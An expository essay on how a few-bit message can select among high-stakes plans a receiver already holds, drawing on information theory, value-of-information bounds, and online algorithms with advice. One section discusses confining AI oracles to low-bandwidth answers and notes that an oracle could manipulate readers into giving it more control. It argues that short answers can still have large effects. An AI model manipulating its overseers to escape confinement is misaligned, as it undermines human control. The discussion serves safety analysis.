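# How a message of a few bits can decide among consequential plans the receiver already holds

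## Choosing from a list that both sides already hold

A selection message names one option on a list and describes nothing else. "Plan 7" is a selection message, and so is the dish number a customer gives when phoning a takeaway. The sender names the option, and the receiver already holds the list, or menu, and can act on it. A menu can contain options of any kind, such as plans, targets, investments or decisions.

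Very short selection messages can have very large effects. A single word can send an army north instead of south, provided the army has prepared for both marches. People disagree about whether limiting the length of an adviser's messages also limits what the adviser can bring about. Making progress on that question requires a way to measure how short a message is, which information theory provides.

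### Measuring a choice in bits

The measure became standard after Claude Shannon published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in the Bell System Technical Journal in 1948. Shannon wanted to know how much traffic a telegraph or telephone line could carry. He granted that messages usually mean something, but their meaning makes no difference to the engineer. The important fact is that the sender selects each message from a set of possible messages. The designer can't know in advance which one the sender will pick, so the equipment has to handle all of them.

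On this view the amount of information in a message depends on how many other messages the sender could have sent. Shannon measured it with a logarithm, and his example of the relay shows why. A relay is a switch with two positions. One relay has two states, two relays have four between them, three have eight, and ten have 1,024. Each extra relay doubles the number of states, so the number of relays is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. He called the unit a bit, short for "binary digit", and credited the word to J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Naming one of N equally likely options therefore takes

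log₂ N bits,

and, read the other way, k bits can distinguish at most 2^k options.

The teletype machines of Shannon's day had 32 symbols, so each symbol carried five bits. When the number of options is not a power of two, the number of bits is not whole. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, a study of devices that let people spell by brain signals, gives about 5.17 bits for one error-free pick from a grid of 36 cells. A single message in zeros and ones would need six digits. In the game Twenty Questions, a well-designed yes-or-no question yields one bit, as Zheng and Meister (2024) explain in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, so twenty of them can pick out one thing from about a million.

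Suppose a ministry keeps 1,024 emergency plans, each 200 pages long, and a regional office has copies of them all, numbered the same way. At 3,000 characters a page, each plan has 600,000 characters. Computers commonly store a character of plain English in eight bits, so sending the full text of one plan takes 4.8 million bits. Compression would greatly reduce that, because English is predictable. Zheng and Meister, relying on a later estimate by Shannon, put the information content of English at about one bit per character, so even a perfect compressor would leave about 600,000 bits to send.

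Naming the plan takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Two teletype symbols would do it.

Telegraph users already worked this way when Shannon wrote. He mentions commercial codes that replaced common words and phrases with groups of four or five letters, and standard greeting telegrams in which a short sequence of numbers stood for a sentence or two.

### What the ten bits leave out

The saving is real but has conditions, most obviously that the plans must be delivered in advance, because the ten bits contain nothing of the plan itself. Someone had to write the plans and send 204,800 pages to the regional office, which comes to nearly five billion bits at eight bits a character.

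Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe ordinary language in much the same way. On their account, a word is an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, and the listener already holds the content. People spend years acquiring this codebook, but they do it only once, and every message afterwards takes almost no effort. A native speaker of American English has learned roughly 42,000 dictionary words by the age of 20.

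For common nouns such as "penguin", researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, and each person assumed that the others meant the same thing they did. Numbered plans can go wrong in the same way. If the regional office has last year's binder, all ten bits may arrive intact and the office will still carry out the wrong plan.

The message doesn't supply the means to carry out the plan either, so the receiver must already have the trucks, fuel and trained staff. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar point about the human body. A skilled Rubik's cube solver chooses which face to turn or which learned sequence to use, perhaps a few times a second. Finger placement, grip, touch and the cube's mechanics turn that choice into movement, but they don't add to the bit count because they don't change which move the solver has chosen.

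The message also depends on the receiver's willingness to act, which comes from training, law, pay, trust or habit. Vervet monkeys are a simple example, which Xie and Alanwar take from field studies. The monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and those that hear a recording climb, look up or scan the ground, depending on the call. If the three calls were equally likely, each would carry about 1.6 bits. The listener is already disposed to climb a tree before it hears the leopard call. Human institutions build such readiness deliberately, most elaborately among the crews who would receive nuclear launch orders.

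### Length, narrowing and stakes

Three quantities are easy to run together here, and much of the disagreement about short messages comes from sliding between them.

*Length* is the number of bits the sender transmits.

*Narrowing* is the share of possible outcomes that the message rules out. Ten bits that pick one plan from 1,024 equally likely ones rule out 1,023 of them, or 99.9%. Longer messages often narrow more, but not always. If an official writes a 20-page letter and names "plan 614" in the last line, the letter takes about half a million bits to rule out the same 1,023 plans. How much uncertainty a message resolves also depends on what the receiver already expected. If the office was already 99% sure of plan 614 and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other plans, learning the ministry's choice would resolve only about 0.18 of a bit of uncertainty on average, however many digits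 the ministry sent.

*Stakes* are the difference in payoff between the best and worst outcomes the menu makes possible. They can't be inferred from the length of the message or the share of options it rules out. If the 1,024 entries are paint colours for the ministry's corridor, the message still has ten bits and still rules out 99.9% of the options, but the worst outcome is an ugly corridor. If the menu has only two entries, opening a dam's floodgates tonight or keeping them shut, the message needs one bit and rules out only half the options, but it may determine whether a town floods.

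With these terms in place, the main claim is that *for a given menu, consequences scale with the stakes of the choice and not with the length of the message.*

"Scale" here means the gap between what happens if the ministry names the best plan and what happens if it names the worst. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand makes this gap a thousand times larger, but the message that picks one of the 1,024 plans is still ten bits long. Padding the message to ten thousand bits without changing the payoffs leaves the gap the same.

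The stakes are an upper limit on what a message can change. Its worth to the receiver (the value of information) is usually lower, because the receiver might have chosen fairly well without it. The message's length also limits how precisely the sender can choose. Five bits can distinguish only 32 cases, so with 1,024 plans the sender can only point to a group of 32 or agree beforehand with the receiver on 32 favourites. But even a single bit can change the outcome by the full stakes if it decides between the best and worst plans on the list.

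Stated this way, the claim is close to arithmetic, which few people would dispute. The serious objections are about whether the arithmetic measures what matters.

### The claim that a limit on bits is a limit on influence

One rival claim is that an adviser who can send only a few bits can have only a little influence. There are good reasons to believe it. Much of what makes an adviser dangerous takes many bits to send: an argument that wears down the listener's doubts, a detailed threat, instructions for a weapon, a working computer program. None of these fits into ten bits unless the receiver already holds it. And however clever or malicious the sender is, ten bits allow at most 1,024 different messages, so a patient receiver could consider in advance what would happen if each one arrived.

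This has become a practical question because of proposals for AI systems that only give advice. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss the "oracle", an AI confined so that it can only answer questions. Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, for instance by manipulating readers into giving it more control. One remedy Armstrong and O'Rourke consider is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, which is one way to build what they call a low-bandwidth oracle.

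Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of designers who trust no message longer than five bits but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers are tempted to get five bits from each of two oracles and join the halves. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this unless someone can verify the first half before running the second oracle, because two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

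They want to stop the AI from escaping, and they want a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe. They nowhere make the general claim that a short answer must have small effects, and another of their examples points the other way. The AI is asked which company's shares will do best over the next week, and the permitted answers are the companies on a stock exchange. An answer takes a handful of bits, but its effects depend on how much money the investor puts behind it.

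People take in information slowly, and that might still act as a limit. Zheng and Meister reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather around a billion. They count only the differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second at five characters a word, and at one bit per character of English that makes 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text comes out the same. Other activities have similar rates, from about 5 bits per second for pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up, through 12 for memorising a scrambled Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

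The slow rate at which people process information hardly limits choosing among plans, though it severely limits sending them. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among 1,024 plans in one second. Zheng and Meister use the same figure for the 2¹⁰ actions or thoughts open to a person in the next second. They regard many of their estimates as good to within a factor of two, which would put the time for a ten-bit choice between half a second and two seconds. Taking in the 600,000 bits of the chosen plan would require nearly 17 hours at the same rate, or four to six hours at the faster rate they give for reading.

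Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the figure as a limit on deliberate thought but not on the unconscious control of movement, where they think far more information flows. This objection does not affect the calculation, because choosing a plan is highly deliberate. A more relevant caution is that these rates come mostly from practised people doing tasks with a clear right answer. They show how fast somebody can register a choice and act on it, but a sensible official would presumably want to think for much longer than a second before obeying the message.

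### The claim that the menu has the power

The other rival claim accepts that short messages can precede enormous effects but denies that the messages are responsible for them. The ten bits do nothing without the plans, whereas the office would still have the plans, trucks and staff without the message, and could pick a plan for itself. On this view, the people who wrote the list decided what could happen, and the sender only chose from it. Jiang's description of conversation is partly similar: the speaker supplies a small amount of information that indexes a large shared background, and most of what is conveyed comes from that background. Anyone who holds this view would try to improve safety by removing plans that nobody should ever carry out, rather than by counting the adviser's bits.

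The main claim already includes part of this, since the stakes are by definition a property of the list of plans. How much of the outcome to attribute to the message and how much to the list is still in dispute, and the answer seems to depend on which is held fixed. If the binder of plans is fixed, only the message explains why the office carried out plan 614 rather than plan 615, but if the message is fixed, only the binder explains why "614" led the office to empty a city rather than repaint a corridor.

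## What theorems say about a few bits of advice

For a receiver with a given set of plans, how much a short message adds can be worked out exactly. Decision theorists have done this for the average case and computer scientists for the worst case. Some computer scientists have also studied what happens when the message is wrong.

### What a message is worth to the receiver

Ronald Howard gave the average its standard form in a 1966 paper called *Information Value Theory*. The receiver doesn't know some fact x about the world, such as which way a flood will run, but gives each possibility a probability p(x). Each plan a on the menu would pay u(a, x) if x turned out to be true. Without a message, the receiver can do no better than pick the plan with the highest average payoff. The baseline is therefore

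V₀ = maxₐ Σₓ p(x) u(a, x),

where the sum averages one plan's payoff over the possibilities and "max" picks the best plan. When a message m arrives, the receiver replaces p(x) with a revised probability p(x | m) and chooses again. Averaged over all the messages that might arrive, the payoff is

V₁ = Σₘ p(m) maxₐ Σₓ p(x | m) u(a, x),

and the value of information is V₁ − V₀.

The two formulas differ only in when the receiver chooses. In V₀ the receiver chooses before any message, so one plan has to serve for every possibility. In V₁ the receiver chooses after the message and can carry out one plan after "7" and another after "8". All of the message's value comes from this freedom. That value is never negative for a receiver who knows what the messages mean, because such a receiver can always ignore them.

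An article for managers, *Information Systems in Management Science*, gives the same definition in words and then calls applying it to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". That seems fair, since someone would have to supply a probability for every circumstance and a payoff for every plan in each circumstance. The theorems avoid this difficulty by setting limits that hold whatever those numbers are.

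To see where the limits come from, suppose the receiver holds eight plans, each equally likely to be the right one. The right plan is worth S and the others are worth nothing. Without advice, the receiver picks at random and gets S/8 on average. If one bit tells the receiver which half of the list contains the right plan, four candidates remain and the average value rises to S/4. Two bits leave two candidates and an average of S/2, and three bits identify the right plan, so the receiver gets S.

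Messages of one, two and three bits are worth S/8, 3S/8 and 7S/8 more than the baseline. The third bit adds S/2, four times as much as the first, because the receiver is still guessing among four plans after the first bit.

The receiver's chance of success is the same however the sender uses the single bit, provided that both answers are possible. Instead of naming a half of the list, the sender could answer the question "Is it plan 1?" One time in eight the answer is yes and the receiver collects S. Otherwise the receiver guesses among the remaining seven plans, so the overall chance of success is 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7), which is again a quarter. Because the answer is usually no, it resolves only about 0.54 of a bit of uncertainty on average by Shannon's measure. The payoff in this example depends on how many different messages the sender could have sent, not on the average uncertainty they resolve.

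### A limit on the ratio

The eight-plan pattern generalises. If no payoff is negative, k bits can multiply the baseline by at most 2^k.

To see why, take one possible message, say "plan 7", and look only at the occasions on which it arrives. Now imagine a receiver who carries out plan 7 on every occasion, whatever the message. This stubborn receiver earns the same amount on the "plan 7" occasions, plus whatever plan 7 pays on all the others, which is never less than zero. But V₀ is the most that any fixed plan can earn. So the "plan 7" occasions contribute at most V₀ to the average payoff, and the same goes for every other message. There are at most 2^k messages, and adding up their contributions gives

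V₁ ≤ 2^k V₀.

The eight-plan example reaches this limit exactly at one, two and three bits.

Security researchers reached the same limit while studying how much harm a leak could do. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, imagined an attacker who makes a guess after seeing the output of a program that handles a secret. A gain function g gives the attacker's profit from each guess for each possible secret. The attacker might profit from guessing part of the secret, or something close to it. The program corresponds to the sender, the attacker to the receiver and the guesses to the menu, so the attacker's best average gain is V₀ before seeing the output and V₁ afterwards. The *g-leakage* is log₂(V₁/V₀).

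Their main result is now known as the Miracle Theorem, the name used in a 2014 sequel by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. The theorem concerns a table with a row for each secret and a column for each output, where each entry is the probability that the secret produces the output. The program's *min-capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column. By the theorem, g-leakage never exceeds min-capacity, whatever the attacker believed beforehand or wants. For a k-bit message, the table has at most 2^k columns and no entry above 1, so the min-capacity is at most k bits, which is the 2^k limit again.

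The table also shows how much noise reduces a message's value. In one example from the 2014 paper, a cancer test comes back positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. The largest entries in the two columns of its table are 0.90 and 0.93, which add up to 1.83. The test can therefore multiply somebody's payoff by at most 1.83, whereas a perfectly reliable bit could double it.

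The theorem is useful to anyone guarding a secret, because defenders rarely know what an attacker is after and the same cap applies to every menu. But the cap limits only a ratio, so an adviser restricted to a few bits can still have a large influence. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds random ten-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program that reveals one user's password. For an attacker who needs the complete list, the chance of guessing it rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still practically zero. For an attacker who would be satisfied with any single account, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The factor is 1,024 in both cases.

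### A limit on the difference

People who worry about consequences presumably care about the amount a message adds, so a limit on the difference would be more useful. It takes one more line of algebra. Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and R. The limit on the ratio can be rewritten as V₀ ≥ V₁/2^k, and therefore

V₁ − V₀ ≤ V₁(1 − 2^−k) ≤ R(1 − 2^−k).

One bit can add at most R/2, two bits 3R/4, and ten bits about 99.9% of R. The floodgate example from the previous section reaches the one-bit limit. If opening the gates and keeping them shut are equally likely to be right, and the right choice is worth R more than the wrong one, one correct bit raises the average from R/2 to R. Alvim and colleagues get a matching limit of 1 − 1/N for a message that perfectly identifies one of N secrets, when gains range over one unit.

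This limit makes precise the claim that consequences scale with the stakes, since doubling R doubles the limit at every message length. Cutting the message from ten bits to one lowers the limit only by about half, and one bit is the shortest message an adviser can send. The factor of one half arises because a receiver without that bit would still guess right half the time.

The limit on the ratio may not hold when payoffs can be negative. Suppose a firm can launch a product or do nothing. A launch earns 100 in a good market and loses 98 in a bad one, and the two kinds of market are equally likely. Without advice, launching earns 1 on average, slightly better than doing nothing. With one correct bit, the firm launches only in good markets and averages 50. That is 50 times the baseline, while the formula gives a limit of 2. If the loss were 100 instead of 98, the baseline would be zero and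 the ratio would be undefined.

The proof fails at the step that involves the stubborn receiver. A firm that launched every time would make the same profits in good markets but also take losses in bad ones, so it would earn less than a firm that launched only in good markets.

The limit on the difference still holds when some payoffs are negative. Payoffs in this example run from −98 to 100, so R is 198 and one bit can add at most 99. Here it adds 49. Adding 98 to every payoff shows why the negative numbers don't affect the limit. All the payoffs are then zero or more, the baseline becomes 99, and the average with the bit becomes 148. The difference is still 49, but the ratio has fallen from 50 to about 1.5, although nothing about the firm or the market has changed. Serious decisions often involve losses and rarely have a natural zero, so the limit on the difference is the safer guide.

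The 2^k limit also assumes that the receiver cares about the ordinary average. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) derives limits for attackers who average their gains differently, and some of these are higher than the usual one. A cautious receiver, for example, might average the square roots of the payoffs and then square the result, which marks down long shots. By this reckoning a blind pick among the eight plans is worth only S/64. Three bits still bring in S, so they multiply the value by 64 instead of 8. (Investors who reinvest their winnings have a different yardstick again, the growth rate of their wealth.)

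### Messages that change nothing

These limits are upper bounds, and a message can be worth nothing. If the same plan is best whichever message arrives, choosing after the message is no better than choosing before it, and V₁ equals V₀. If the ministry sent the full text of plan 614 to an office that was about to carry it out anyway, the 4.8 million bits would be worth nothing.

The cancer test shows the same thing with a single bit. Suppose one person in 125 has cancer and someone wants only to guess each diagnosis correctly. Even after a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%, because there are nearly ten false alarms for every cancer found. The best guess is "no cancer" whether the result is positive or negative, so the test is worthless for this purpose.

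Now suppose that spotting a cancer counts 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy person. The best guess then follows the test result, and the test multiplies the average reward by 1.83, the most its min-capacity allows. The test and the patients are unchanged, but the receiver now has a reason to act on the result.

### Two ways to fill a knapsack

So far the receiver has had correct probabilities and an honest sender. Senders who choose messages for their own ends need a separate theory, but computer scientists already do without the probabilities when they study *online algorithms*, which have to make decisions as their input arrives, piece by piece, and can't take them back. The standard measure of such an algorithm is its *competitive ratio*. For costs, divide the algorithm's cost on an input by the lowest cost possible for someone who had seen the whole input in advance. For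 gains, divide the highest gain possible for that person by the algorithm's. A result of 1 is perfect, and the competitive ratio is the worst result over all possible inputs.

In *advice complexity*, a branch of this field, an oracle sees the whole input and writes down some bits before the algorithm starts. (An oracle here is a mathematical device that knows everything and is always right, not an AI.) Researchers ask how many bits the algorithm has to read to achieve a given ratio. An algorithm that reads k bits is in effect a menu of up to 2^k algorithms, and the advice is a selection message that picks one. As Böckenhauer, Gehnen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Unbounded Knapsack*, the oracle must always supply the full number of bits, because otherwise it could convey extra information through the length of the advice.

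The knapsack problem is the best illustration of what one bit can do. A knapsack has room for items of total size 1. Items arrive one at a time, and the packer must permanently accept or reject each one. In the simple version, an item's value equals its size, so the packer wants to fill the knapsack as much as possible.

Without advice, no finite ratio is possible. Suppose the first item has size 0.001. If the packer refuses it and nothing else comes, the knapsack stays empty when it could have held that item. If the packer takes it and an item of size 1 comes next, the second item doesn't fit, and the packer ends up with a thousandth of what was possible. Making the first item smaller can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

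A single bit brings the ratio down to 2. The oracle uses it to report whether any item larger than one half will arrive. If one will, the packer refuses everything until it appears and then packs it, which leaves the knapsack more than half full. If none will, the packer takes every item that fits. The result is optimal if they all fit. Otherwise, the first item that doesn't fit has a size of at most one half, so the knapsack must already be more than half full. Even an optimal packing has a total size of at most 1, so the ratio is never worse than 2.

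Taking everything fails when a full-sized item follows a tiny one, and waiting for a large item fails when none comes, so neither strategy is enough on its own. Each takes only a sentence to state, and the packer can learn both long before seeing any items.

With n items, adding more bits leaves the ratio at 2 until the total reaches log₂(n − 1), rounded down, according to the summary of earlier results in *Advice for Online Knapsack with Removable Items* (Böckenhauer, Dreier and colleagues, 2020). With 1,025 items, nine bits therefore guarantee no more than one bit does.

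A particular set of inputs shows why. Up to 1,024 items arrive in turn, each slightly larger than half the knapsack and slightly smaller than the one before, so only one of them fits. The sequence then stops at some point, and one last item arrives that would exactly fill the knapsack together with the item just before it. A packer who took that preceding item can fill the knapsack. A packer who took an earlier, slightly larger one has no room for the last item, and a packer who took nothing can now get only the last item, which is slightly smaller than half the knapsack. To fill much more than half the knapsack, the packer needs to know which of the 1,024 items to take, and nine bits can distinguish only 512.

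Advice that grows in proportion to log n can bring the ratio as close to 1 as one likes, though smaller margins take more bits. A perfect result takes n bits, one for each item, telling the packer whether to take it. For 1,025 items that is 1,025 bits, whereas the first bit alone reduces the ratio from unbounded to 2.

If items have values unrelated to their sizes, the ratio stays unlimited even with one bit of advice. For example, three items might each fill the whole knapsack and be worth 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the sequence might stop after any of them. One bit can only choose between two strategies, which can't cover all three endings.

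Letting the packer throw items out leaves less room for advice to improve the result, since the best ratio without advice is then about 1.62. Böckenhauer and colleagues reduce it to about 1.41 with one bit that chooses between two strategies. They also describe a simpler pair that achieves 1.5. The oracle reports whether some best packing contains more than one item between a third and two thirds of the knapsack's capacity. If so, the packer keeps the smallest such item until another fits beside it, and the two fill at least two thirds of the knapsack. If not, the packer keeps the largest item of at least one third seen so far and adds items smaller than a third as they come. If the knapsack overflows, the packer throws out small items until the rest fit, which leaves a gap of at most one third.

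A packer who has two suitable strategies can get much of the improvement over an unlimited ratio without any information about what is coming. For the simple knapsack without removal, Böckenhauer and colleagues report that one random bit also achieves a ratio of 2 on average, and that further random bits don't improve it. The correct bit still has an advantage, since it guarantees half the best result on every input, while a random bit achieves that only on average.

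A variant of the problem, in which the packer may take as many copies of an item as will fit, gives the opposite result. The ratio without advice is 2, and a single coin toss does not improve it, but one correct bit lowers it to 1.5.

### Renting skis on a wrong bit

These results assume that the oracle never makes a mistake. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, drop this assumption and give every algorithm two competitive ratios, a *trusted* ratio for when the advice is correct and an *untrusted* ratio for when an adversary chooses the worst advice it can.

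In the first example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, the cheapest choice costs the number of skiing days or 10, whichever is less. Without advice, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the season ends before the tenth day, the skier has paid the minimum. Otherwise, the skier has paid 9 in rent and 10 for the skis, a total of 19 when 10 would have been enough, so the competitive ratio is 1.9.

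In the ski-rental problem, one correct bit tells the skier whether to buy on the first day or rent throughout. The skier then spends as little as possible, which is a competitive ratio of 1.

But suppose the bit means "rent", the skier obeys, and the season lasts 1,000 days. The skier pays 1,000 instead of 10, a ratio of 100. In a season of 10,000 days the ratio would be 1,000, so it has no upper limit. The message is still one bit, and the damage depends only on how long the skier obeys it. The opposite mistake is less serious, since a skier who buys on the first day and skis only once pays 10 instead of 1.

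Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a family of hedged rules. The bit is now a prediction of whether the season will be shorter than 10 days. If the prediction is yes, the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth if the season is still going. If the prediction is no, the skier buys on day k, a number from 1 to 10 chosen beforehand. With a purchase price of B, the trusted ratio is 1 + (k − 1)/B and the untrusted ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/k.

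With k = 5, if the bit correctly indicates a long season, the skier pays 14 (4 in rent and 10 for the skis) when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.4. If the bit wrongly indicates a long season, the worst case is a season that ends on the fifth day, just after the purchase. The skier has then paid 14 when 5 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.8. If it wrongly indicates a short season, the skier still buys on the tenth day, and the ratio is only 1.9.

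| Rule, with a purchase price of 10 | Ratio if the bit is correct | Worst ratio if the bit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey completely | 1 | no limit (100 in a season of 1,000 days) |
| Hedge, k = 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Hedge, k = 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Hedge, k = 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Hedge, k = 10 (ignores the bit) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The first two rules differ only in that, with k = 1, a skier who has been told to rent stops renting on the tenth day. This costs nothing when the bit is correct, because a short season ends before the tenth day. A skier who reaches that day can see that the bit was wrong, and the hedged rule uses this to avoid the unlimited loss from continuing to rent. The rest of the risk is harder to remove, because a skier who buys too early can't undo the purchase, and waiting longer before buying costs money whenever the advice to buy is right.

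For fixed rules, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no amount of advice, not even the exact length of the season, improves on the trade-off that one bit achieves. In the case of k = 5, a skier with a long, detailed message might want a trusted ratio of 1.4 or better. If the season lasts 15 days, the best possible cost is 10. When the message is truthful, the skier can therefore spend no more than 14 and has to buy by the fifth day.

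If the same message arrives in a season that ends on the day of that purchase, the skier still buys, having read the same words and skied on the same days up to that moment, and pays at least 2.8 times the minimum. A longer message would not help, because the problem is having to buy early on someone else's word.

The proof does not cover skiers who randomise. Choosing the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, achieves an average ratio of about 1.58 without any advice. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) uses this classic result as its benchmark. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an earlier randomised rule with advice beats every fixed rule on the trade-off between trusted and untrusted ratios, however much advice the fixed rule uses.

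Extra bits do help in some other problems. One is a bidding game in which the player makes larger and larger bits of money offers until one reaches a hidden number, and pays the sum of all the bids. Doubling the bid each time gives a ratio of 4 without advice. A player who wants to keep the untrusted ratio at 4 can lower the trusted ratio to about 2.83 with one bit, 2.38 with two and 2.18 with three. The player only needs to prepare several doubling sequences, each starting slightly higher than the last, and use the advice to pick the one with a bid just above the hidden number. Advice that states the number exactly gives a trusted ratio of 2, which no fixed number of bits can reach. The first bit therefore provides more than half of the improvement possible with unlimited advice.

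The harm from a wrong selection also depends on the other options. Another problem is to keep a list in a good order when looking up an item takes longer the further down it is. Two bits can pick the best of three known methods for rearranging the list. The ratio is then 5/3 if the bits are correct and 5/2 if they are wrong, compared with 2 for the best fixed method without advice. Wrong bits do limited harm because none of the three methods is terrible. Bad advice can do much more harm in a problem about packing items into bins. An algorithm that relies fully on its advice achieves a ratio of 1.5 when the advice is good, slightly better than the 1.58 available without advice, but bad advice can raise its ratio to 6.

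Richer advice can improve the average result even when it can't improve the worst case. Kim and Fan give the skier a full probability distribution over the length of the season. In one of their examples, the skis cost 3, and the season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying immediately costs 3, and renting throughout costs 1.8 on average. A skier who knows the distribution can rent on the first day and buy on the second, for an average of 1.6. A skier given only a single predicted number of days would either buy at once or never buy. In simulations with several kinds of distribution, their method did roughly 5 to 20% better than methods adapted from single-number predictions when the forecast was accurate.

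A forecast like this takes many more bits than "rent" or "buy", and it can be wrong or deliberately misleading. Kim and Fan guard against bad forecasts by requiring the skier to buy within a fixed window, whatever the forecast implies. With a purchase price of 10, a window from day 5 to day 20 keeps the ratio at or below 2.9 however bad the forecast is.

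## Whether the message or the prepared list causes the effect

The theorems on advice assume the receiver already has a list of plans and concern what a message adds to it. A sceptic can object that this leaves out most of the work, which is preparing the list. Suppose an engineer wires a hundred doors to one switch, so that they all open or all close together. In an online discussion of a similar example, one commenter argued that the switch has only one bit of control. On this view, the engineer did the hard part by cutting an enormous number of possible futures down to two, and the person at the switch only picks one of them.

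### Bits of optimization

The measure behind this objection goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller this fraction, the more impressive the result. The base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal is the number of *bits of optimization*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is a quarter and the result counts as two bits. Achieving the best of 1,024 outcomes counts as ten bits.

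Yudkowsky also imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to "saved" takes one bit of optimization, because only one of the two outcomes is at least as good as "saved". The measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so a switch for a porch light would get the same score. The sceptic can be right that a message exerts one bit of control even if that message decides whether the world survives.

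The score also depends on which outcomes one counts. A hundred separate doors have 2^100 possible arrangements, so getting them all open scores 100 bits. Once the engineer has wired them together, only two arrangements remain, and the same result scores one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by measuring how likely an equally good outcome would have been by default, for instance if nobody had acted. A reader of that post replied with an example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher. The reader thought finding the right default was basically the whole problem.

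Bits are a poor measure of what the engineer and the person at the button each achieved, even though crediting them with 99 bits and one bit gives the right total. Suppose the building is on fire and each open door saves one person. If the doors are separate and chance sets each one, 50 are open on average. If the doors are wired together and chance sets the button, either all of them are open or none are, and the average is still 50. The engineer's 99 bits therefore save nobody by themselves. Deliberately opening one separate door and leaving the rest to chance saves half a person more on average, while deliberately pressing "open" on the wired system saves 50 more.

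### What a password can unlock

John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agents, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. He conjectured that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of optimization. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* takes up his question.

Wentworth measured optimization differently from Yudkowsky. In Wentworth's setup, a person receives a random goal, observes part of the world and acts. The bits of optimization are the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. If the person can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes at will, the onlooker learns ten bits about the goal.

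The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose a lamp lights when two switches are in different positions, and one of them is set at random. A person who controls the other switch without seeing the first has no influence on the lamp, which will be on half the time whatever they do. If they can see the first switch, they can turn the lamp on or off at will, so observing one bit raises their control from zero bits to one.

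Wentworth then found a counterexample, helped by another commenter's suggestions. A channel can carry a million bits, but a random 50-bit password guards it. The sender submits a message together with a guess at the password. The channel delivers the message if the guess is right and outputs only zeros otherwise. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. Knowing the password raises this to about a million bits, whereas the conjecture allowed an increase of at most 50.

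In another example from the same discussion, the sender observes only one bit. The sender submits a number with 1,001 binary digits. The channel delivers either only even numbers or only odd ones, with equal probability, and replaces the rest with zero. A sender who knows which kind gets through has to fix the last digit but can choose the other 1,000 freely. A sender who doesn't know loses half the messages and conveys about 500 bits on average. Knowing that one bit roughly doubles what the sender can convey, and it would add more bits if the numbers were longer.

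Wentworth guessed that observing one bit can roughly double control at most, apart from cases like the lamp, where control starts at zero. One argument is that a person who can't observe the bit can guess it and be right half the time. Similar reasoning limits the factor by which advice can multiply a payoff. Another commenter saw no reason to expect any cap, and nobody in the discussion proved one.

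In these examples, the person who learns the short string goes on to send a long message. A regional office is in the same position when a ministry sends it ten bits and it then does something long, such as carrying out a 200-page plan. Someone watching the office can learn at most ten bits about what the ministry wanted, because the ministry had only 1,024 possible messages. So the sceptic is right that the ministry's control is at most ten bits. But the counterexamples concern the office, and they show that ten bits can add far more than ten bits to what it can do.

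### Two limits that survive

Other versions of the conjecture are true. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd compared a controller that observes a system with one that acts blindly. They proved that each bit the controller observes adds at most one bit to the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state that blind control could achieve.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates this with a game. A computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, and the player enters a string of the same length. If the two match, the computer outputs five zeros. If they don't, it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The output starts with five bits of uncertainty, and the best strategy without seeing any digits leaves 4.94. Seeing one digit lowers this to 4.85, and seeing all five lowers it to zero.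 When the player sees four digits and guesses the last, about 2.8 bits remain. Seeing the fifth digit therefore removes nearly three bits, which the theorem allows because it limits only the total reduction from all the digits.

Measuring uncertainty about the output doesn't help much with the password. A wrong guess produces all zeros, so the output is almost perfectly predictable even when the sender knows nothing. The measure doesn't reflect the sender's ability to choose the output after learning the password.

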